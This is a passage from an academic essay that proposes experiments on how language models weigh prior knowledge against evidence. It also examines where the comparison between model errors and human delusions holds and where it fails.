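The Fisher task can compare several of these explanations at once, because the experimenter knows the strength of both the prior and the evidence. In a proposed version for language models, the experimenter could tell the model that a fisherman caught a red fish in lake A or lake B, that he went to lake A on 70 of his last 100 trips, and that 30 of the 50 fish in lake A are red, compared with 20 of the 50 in lake B. The model must reply with a single letter. The trips favour lake A by 7 to 3 and the fish by 3 to 2. Multiplying these gives odds of 3.5 to 1, so the probability of lake A should be about 78%.

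1. Vary the share of trips to lake A from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, and the share of red fish in the same way. This gives 81 combinations.
2. Swap the names of the lakes, reverse the order of the two facts, and write the story in ten different ways. With 81 combinations, that makes 3,240 prompts.
3. For each prompt, record the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" and take the logarithm of their ratio.
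4. Fit the simple, weighted and circular models separately for each wording, and compare how well they predict combinations left out of the fitting.

The model should answer without first writing out its reasoning, because otherwise it may apply Bayes' rule and the experiment would test its arithmetic.

The most revealing number is the slope, meaning how much the answer's log odds rise when the log odds from the fish rise by 1. Bayes' rule gives a slope of exactly 1. In the weighted model it can be lower but never higher, because even complete trust in the fish counts them only once. A slope of 2 near the middle of the scale would mean that the fish count twice, so that evidence worth 60% produces 69% confidence. In the circular model, the slope at the middle is

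$$(2w_s - 1)\,\bigl[\,1 + 2\alpha_s\,(w_s + w_p - 1)\,\bigr]$$

where $w_s$ and $w_p$ are the trust in the fish and in the trips, and $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the ascending loops. With both weights at 0.9, the slope is 0.8 without loops and about 2.1 when $\alpha_s$ is 1. A slope below 1 does not rule loops out, though. The healthy participants tested by Jardri and colleagues had average weights of 0.64 and 0.56. With those weights, $\alpha_s$ would have to exceed 6 before the slope passed 1.

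Poor calibration can produce the same result. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had to divide Gemma's log odds by 3.3 to make its confidence match its accuracy, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's by 4.1. A sound reasoner with Gemma's calibration would show a slope of 3.3 for both the fish and the trips. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) separates this kind of overall gain from the weight given to each source, and the Fisher task needs the same separation.

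Prompts that state the conclusion outright ("there is a 70% chance that the fish came from lake A") require no combining of evidence, so their slope estimates the gain. If the slope for the fish is still above 1 after dividing by this estimate, the model is giving the fish too much influence. This control is better than calibrating the model on the Fisher task itself, which would also remove any real double counting. However, it would miss a loop that also repeated stated probabilities.

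Asking for a letter causes a related problem. A model trained to give the best answer may choose the likelier lake almost every time, even when its probability is only 60%. The model's log odds would rise steeply in the middle of the scale and then level off, so the fish would have less effect once the trips already favoured their lake. This resembles the interference between sources that Jardri and colleagues took as a sign of loops. The comparison should therefore include a fourth model, which adds the two weighted sources correctly and then distorts the total. This model must give the same answer to any two prompts with the same weighted total, whereas the circular model can give different answers.

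The order and wording of the prompt can also change the slopes. A model that favours whatever it read last will overreact to the fish or the trips, whichever comes second. A model that really overcounts the fish should do so in either order. Results should also be similar across the ten wordings, because a slope of 3 in one and 0.5 in another would reflect phrasing more than inference.

Asking the model for a percentage instead of reading the tokens would introduce further errors. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites evidence that most percentages stated by models fall between 80 and 100. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of the likelihood ratios obtained from GPT-4o in one experiment were infinite, which happens when a model gives one of the possibilities a probability of zero. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that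 larger models do better on a measure of the correlation between expected and observed updates, but correlation doesn't show whether updates are the right size, since a model that made every update twice as large as expected would still have a perfect correlation.

A slope above 1 that survived all these controls would show only that the model gives the evidence too much weight. It would not prove a loop, because a model that answers at once has not written anything to reread. A second version of the task should therefore let the model write one sentence about what the fish suggest before it answers. If the slope rises, and returns to its earlier value when researchers delete the sentence or block attention to it, the model is counting the same evidence again when it reads its own summary. For comparison, some prompts would describe a second red fish caught on the same trip, so the evidence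 should count twice.

### Pitfalls inside the model

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could read both correctness and confidence from Gemma's activations at several positions in the text. Steering at the line break after the answer changed the model's stated confidence, but steering one token later had no effect, even though a probe worked there too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* also treats a feature's selectivity and its influence as separate questions. If a probe found a signal of error while a model persisted in a false claim, researchers would still need to show that intervening on that signal changed what the model said.

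Blocking attention can fail because information takes another route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes how the tokens between a question and its answer absorb the question's content, so the final token can get it from them even when it cannot attend to the question. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues met this problem when they blocked the path from the line break to the place where Gemma states its confidence. Blocking had no effect when the prompt put more than a hundred tokens in between. With a shorter prompt, it changed up to 21% of the responses, compared with about 10% for a control position. If added confidence survived a block, researchers would have to rule out such indirect routes before rejecting circular inference.

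Steering and removing directions can damage unrelated abilities. When Armstrong removed the shared direction at every position in Gemma-2-27B, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 1,440%. Leaving the first token alone reduced the rise to 10%. Even then, the removal noticeably changed how two other models answered standalone questions. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in Gemma3-4B. Restricting what the model could see while adjusting its attention heads raised the share of wrongly confident verdicts it corrected from 9.5% to 40.4%, but the share of correct verdicts it spoiled rose from 0.7% to 6.1%. Every intervention on persistent errors therefore needs a matched set of correct answers, so that researchers can measure how many it spoils.

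Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which may work differently internally from frontier models. In Armstrong's three smallest chat models, ten attention heads accounted for all of the earlier answer's influence, but in models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40%. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, reversed the direction in which the heads pushed the second answer. Finding a circuit in one model with one prompt therefore does little to show where to look in another.

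When a model's weights are private, only the company that holds them can run the full experiments. Outside researchers can still delete the model's earlier answer, reverse the order of the evidence or attribute a statement to someone else. If none of these changes affects a frontier model's persistent errors, a circuit that explains their effects in a small model is unlikely to explain the frontier model's errors.

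## Where the comparison with delusion fails

Even if experiments showed that a language model overweights its prior or fails to use an internal warning, its errors would still differ from delusions in subject matter, cause and development over time, and the experiments would not show that the model believes or perceives anything. Some of these differences only limit the comparison, because the same fault could occur in both cases but explain less in one of them. Others rule out particular versions of the comparison, because the model lacks what those versions compare.

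### Ideas that nobody else would consider

Delusions concentrate on a few themes. *Bayesian Psychiatry and the Social Focus of Delusions* (Williams and Montagnese) notes that almost all of them concern the person's standing among other people, and that the most common kind is the belief that somebody means the person harm. A language model's false answers tend to concern things like birthdays and paper titles, and they are more common where the training text was thin or wrong. They are also plausible, in that an invented founding date sounds as likely as the real one, whereas few people would seriously consider that an impostor has replaced their wife.

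In *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, Bortolotti proposes that we call a belief delusional when we find it implausible and unshakeable and it seems central to the speaker's identity. A false founding date might be unshakeable, but it is not implausible and does not seem central to the speaker's identity.

Parrott (2019) argues in *Delusional Predictions and Explanations* that predictive processing, the general theory of the brain behind predictive coding accounts, does not explain why anyone considers such implausible ideas. He imagines going to Greece for the summer instead of Spain, where he usually goes, because Spain has become too expensive. The price explains why he did not go to Spain, but not why he chose Greece over Italy or staying at home. Similarly, a wave of overly precise prediction errors might explain why someone stops believing that the woman in front of them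 is their mother, but not why they decide she is an imposter. They could have concluded that she had changed her appearance or that they had a brain injury, or they could have suspended judgement.

A modeller can fill this gap by giving the imposter idea a suitable prior, as Coltheart and colleagues and McKay did. Parrott responds that whatever produced the prior is then part of the explanation. Bayes' rule applies only to hypotheses a person is already considering. No one can consider every possible explanation, and Parrott thinks people normally never consider most delusional ones.

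Parrott suggests three ways in which the brain could go wrong when it produces candidate ideas. It might let through ideas that background knowledge normally excludes. It might stop producing candidates too early, which would inflate the probability of those it had. If it stopped at ten equally likely candidates instead of twenty, for example, each would have a probability of 10% rather than 5%. Or an overwhelming error signal might wipe out all the existing candidates, so that whatever came to mind next would become one. Parrott concedes that none of these suggestions explains how the person comes to think of an imposter.

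*Delusions and the Predictive Mind* defends predictive processing against this criticism. It argues that believing nothing may not be workable in the circumstances, and that aberrant prediction errors may rule out the more sensible alternatives. It also distinguishes three ways of acquiring a delusional idea, all based on experience in a broad sense. This answer is reasonable, but it shifts much of the explanation from how evidence is weighted to the person's history.

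Parrott's puzzle hardly arises for a language model. The model has a fixed vocabulary and gives every token at least a tiny probability, so every sentence up to a given length is already a candidate. "1842" is also an obvious kind of answer to a question about a founding date. The comparison therefore cannot explain the content of delusions, such as where the idea of an imposter comes from.

The comparison may still help to explain why a false idea persists once someone has it. Parrott acknowledges that not every delusion is outlandish. Some people falsely believe that their partner is unfaithful, and some paralysed patients believe that they can move their arm. So whatever fault maintains a delusion does not require the idea to be implausible.

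Threatening content also would not prove that a machine's errors had the same cause as a patient's. De Boer and colleagues report that 38% of the hallucinations produced by the speech recogniser Whisper contain explicit harm, such as violence or offensive stereotypes. The voices that patients hear are often threatening or abusive too, but Whisper's content comes from statistical patterns in its training data, not from fear or a sense of threat.

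### Relief, social life and reward

Delusions occur in people with schizophrenia, dementia, multiple sclerosis and brain injury, but Bongiorno and Parrott point out in *Delusions and Empiricism* that none of these conditions is enough by itself to cause them. Most of the 74 models of delusion maintenance that Lincoln and colleagues reviewed include some form of avoidance or reward. Eight of the 74 are mainly about motives and six are mainly about social life. One suggestion is that a paranoid belief protects someone with low self-esteem from a more painful belief. A man who has lost his job might find it easier to believe that his colleagues plotted against him than that he did the work badly.

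Williams and Montagnese suggest that open suspicion drives other people away, and that the loss of trust gives the person more reason to be suspicious. A language model has no friendships to lose in this way, and it isn't known to have self-esteem to protect.

Reward in training partly resembles the relief that is supposed to strengthen a delusion. If graders give points for confident answers, training makes such answers more likely. But relief follows a particular belief and can strengthen it every day, whereas graders usually reward a way of answering, such as guessing instead of admitting ignorance, and the reward stops when training ends. The resemblance would be closer if a grader repeatedly marked one falsehood as correct, but the model would still have learned the falsehood because the grader was mistaken, not because it offered any comfort.

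It is uncertain whether relief and avoidance keep delusions going. If they do, a language model could share the faulty inference but not the motives that sustain it for years. That would limit the comparison, but it could still apply to how people weigh evidence, since a theory of that doesn't depend on why they welcome the conclusion.

### A brain that keeps learning

Delusions often become firmer with time. Williams and Montagnese report that people in a first episode of psychosis often recognise that their delusional thoughts are implausible, whereas people with long-standing schizophrenia tend to have fixed delusions. Lincoln and colleagues describe a proposal by Spitzer that a lasting delusion gradually becomes part of how the cortex represents events. The delusion could then outlast the disturbance that produced it, because the anxiety of changing one's whole view of the world makes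 it harder for the brain to reorganise.

A language model's weights normally do not change from one conversation to the next. De Boer and colleagues note that newer versions of ChatGPT can store some information between conversations, but users control this memory, and the system does not integrate it into a continuously updated model of itself.

A patient keeps a delusion while learning other things every day, so something must protect the delusion from that learning. A model does not learn between conversations, so it needs no such protection to give the same wrong date in January and June. The comparison between a lasting delusion and a false answer repeated in every fresh conversation therefore fails. Within a conversation, however, the model can respond to new context, and the comparison still holds if it gives too little weight to good evidence there.

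Training is a better counterpart to the development of an illness, since it lasts for weeks or months and changes the model's weights. In some theories, priors are weak early in psychosis and strong later. Researchers could look for a similar sequence by testing whether the same false answer is harder to correct in copies of a model saved later in training. Training would still differ from psychosis because developers choose most of a model's training text, whereas a suspicious person influences what they learn next by looking for signs of a plot.

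### What it would take to believe an answer

The debate over whether delusions are beliefs gives some idea of what it would take for a language model to believe its own answer. According to Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), beliefs characteristically respond to evidence and guide action. Delusions often seem to do neither. Bortolotti still regards them as beliefs, and Hohwy and Rajan, in *Delusions as Forensically Disturbing*, are convinced by her argument that the objections from irrationality either fail to apply to delusions or apply equally to beliefs that everyone considers normal.

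By this standard, a model's answer could be irrational and still express a belief. Suppose a model gives 1842 as the year a town was founded. If it believes this, it should give the same date when a user rewords the question. It should also give 2042 as the town's 200th anniversary and, if it manages the town's calendar, schedule the celebrations for that year. The same internal state should produce all three responses, so an experimenter who changed that state would change all three. Otherwise, the model may just have learned three separate patterns of text.

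Most errors fail the first of these tests. In the rephrasing experiment by Kim and colleagues, most errors disappeared under at least one variation of the prompt. If a model answers 1842 to one wording, 1851 to another and 1839 to a third, its answers don't reflect a single belief about the date.

Patients can also act against what they claim. A patient may say that the hospital is poisoning the food and eat it anyway, but still make the same claim every time. A language model's claim can change when the question is reworded in ways that don't affect its meaning, which is a strong reason not to attribute a belief to the model in such cases. Errors that persist through every rephrasing are better candidates for beliefs, but they would still have to pass the other tests.

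Theories about weighing evidence don't require belief in this full sense, only a probability that changes as evidence arrives. Because language models have not been shown to have such beliefs, an experiment might show that a model updates as a deluded patient does, but not that the model is convinced of anything.

### Perception without a perceiver

Someone who hallucinates hears or sees something. The brain scans by Powers and colleagues supported this for tones that nobody had played, but no comparable evidence exists for language models. De Boer and colleagues hold that errors in text models involve no perception, and that even Whisper, which receives a sound signal, only calculates which words are likely to match it. They call Whisper's resemblance to human hallucination functional rather than experiential.

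This is also true of models that accept images. The redrawn animals with the wrong number of legs showed what information a model's activations contained, but not that the model saw anything. The comparison therefore fails for hallucination as an experience. Researchers can still ask whether a speech recogniser and a person who hears voices rely too heavily on similar expectations.

Researchers disagree about whether experience matters as much for delusions. Maher held that a delusion is an explanation of a strange conscious experience. According to Parrott, predictive processing theorists tend to think that it explains sensory signals of which the person is unaware, and Coltheart and colleagues take a similar view of Capgras syndrome. If Maher is right, a language model lacks what a delusion is supposed to explain, but on the other accounts its lack of conscious experience does not by itself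 separate it from a deluded patient.

### Dopamine and temperature

De Boer and colleagues compare dopamine with temperature, the setting for randomness in a language model's output. They cite a network model by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues in which dopamine and related chemicals adjust gain, which is how strongly cells respond to their input. Higher gain helps the network distinguish signals from noise but can make false alarms more likely. Similarly, a higher temperature produces more varied text but more errors. De Boer and colleagues point out that temperature is a single number, whereas dopamine acts on several kinds of receptor in many parts of the brain.

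The mathematics shows a more basic problem. A language model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores to probabilities with the temperature $T$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The log odds between any two tokens are therefore $(z_1 - z_2)/T$. Suppose a model is choosing only between Paris and London. Its stored knowledge adds 3 to the log odds of Paris, and a false statement in the prompt subtracts 2. The table compares changes in temperature with a change in the weight of the evidence.

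| Setting | Log odds of Paris | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| Temperature 0.5 | (3 − 2) / 0.5 = 2 | 88% |
| Temperature 2 | (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Temperature 1, prompt given double weight | 3 − 4 = −1 | 27% |

Temperature divides the contributions of memory and prompt by the same number. This makes the model's preference sharper or flatter, but no positive temperature can make London the more probable answer. Doubling the weight of the prompt does make London more probable. In predictive coding, a change in precision works like this change in weight, because it alters the balance between prior and evidence.

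The analogy is also unclear about direction. Higher gain sharpens a response, as a lower temperature does, yet de Boer and colleagues associate false output with more dopamine and a higher temperature. Temperature acts only after the last layer, so a change inside the model would be a closer counterpart to gain. For example, researchers could rescale the scores that determine how much each attention head draws from each earlier token, which could change the prompt's influence.

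Temperature can still affect a long answer indirectly. A high temperature makes the software more likely to pick "London", which the model then reads as part of its context. This could start a self-delusion like the one in the boxes example, but the cause would be the new text, not a change in how the model weighs memory against the prompt.

Psychologists use a similar parameter to describe how randomly people choose. In *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, 693 people did a card task in which the best choice changed from time to time, and a social task in which a partner's behaviour changed. More paranoid people had higher "decision temperatures" in the card task, which means their choices were more random. In the social task, they were more rigid in attributing harmful intentions to their partner. A high temperature describes their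 random choices but not their rigidity, which more closely resembles a persistent false belief. The comparison between dopamine and temperature therefore fails to explain why false beliefs persist.

### One framework, opposite faults

The weaknesses of theories of delusion also weaken any comparison with language models. Parrott points out that predictive processing can accommodate opposite explanations. Corlett attributes delusions to prediction errors that carry too much precision, while the philosopher Jakob Hohwy attributes them to excessive reliance on prior expectations. Experiments on priors have also given conflicting results. Parrott regards this flexibility as a strength, since different delusions may have different causes. But he also warns of overfitting, because a modeller can adjust the parameters of a Bayesian model until it describes even reasoning that looks far from optimal.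 Williams and Montagnese add that the leading predictive coding accounts of two quite different conditions, autism and psychosis, look very similar.

Modellers can reply that predictive processing is a framework, and that the specific models built within it can be shown to be wrong. For instance, simulations with altered precision reproduced how patients track a moving target, and Buck and colleagues found, using simulated listeners, that slow learning alone does not produce the usual signs of hallucination. This is a good reply, but it also rules out loose comparisons with language models. Finding "abnormal precision" in a language model would mean very little unless researchers had said in advance which prior or evidence the model would misjudge, and in which direction.

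*A Reply to Dan Williams on Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Delusions* (Corlett, 2018) responds to a different objection, Williams's doubt that beliefs occupy the higher levels of the same hierarchy that handles perception. If Williams is right, we may learn little about delusions, in people or in machines, from experiments on tones and noisy speech.

### Why delusions concern other people

A general fault in weighing evidence ought to affect beliefs about every subject, so it doesn't readily explain why delusions so often involve persecution. Williams and Montagnese consider this the main weakness of the predictive coding account. They add that deluded people differ only slightly from others on most reasoning tasks, and the difference often disappears when researchers control for general cognitive ability.

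Williams and Montagnese examine several replies. Griffin and Fletcher suggest that other people's intentions are especially hard to infer, so even a minor fault would affect social beliefs first. Williams and Montagnese answer that this predicts general mistakes about people, not a specific belief in their malice. For example, we consider astrologers unreliable without suspecting them of plotting against us. Reed and colleagues found that paranoid people expected more sudden change even in a task that involved no other people, and that rats given methamphetamine behaved similarly. They proposed that such expectations could lead a person to see allies as enemies. Williams and Montagnese ask why the person would not just as easily see enemies as allies.

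Williams and Montagnese suggest that persecutory beliefs could arise when the general fault occurs in a mind that evolution has prepared for social threats. Missing a real threat usually does more harm than a false alarm. If it does 20 times as much harm, taking precautions is worthwhile whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. People may also think of threats first when something strange happens, which would partly answer Parrott's question about where delusional ideas come from. Williams and Montagnese stress that their explanation is speculative.

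Some modellers still see no need for special social mechanisms. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* reports that social and non-social inferences under uncertainty had similar relationships to paranoia, and concludes that general mechanisms carry out both. In *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024) concede that differences in the content of delusions have been hard to explain with the prediction error account. They found that paranoia went with slow learning in two tasks, while conviction in other delusion-like beliefs was related to how people divided their learning between cues that appeared together. These results link different learning faults to different kinds of belief, but they do not explain why slow learning would make someone suspect that others mean them harm.

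Corlett and colleagues argued in 2025 that paranoia can be explained without a dedicated social module. In *Pseudo-approaches lead to pseudo-explanations*, Razavi, Moutoussis and colleagues replied that they had never proposed one. Both sides accept that general processes matter, but they disagree over whether a theory of paranoia must also include how people infer one another's intentions.

The objection about social content is weaker when these theories are applied to language models. Language models make errors on almost every subject, which we would expect from a general fault but also from gaps in the training text. A language model could therefore have the fault that predictive coding describes even if deluded patients do not. Finding that fault in a model would help explain its errors, but it would not be evidence that the model and the patients had anything in common.
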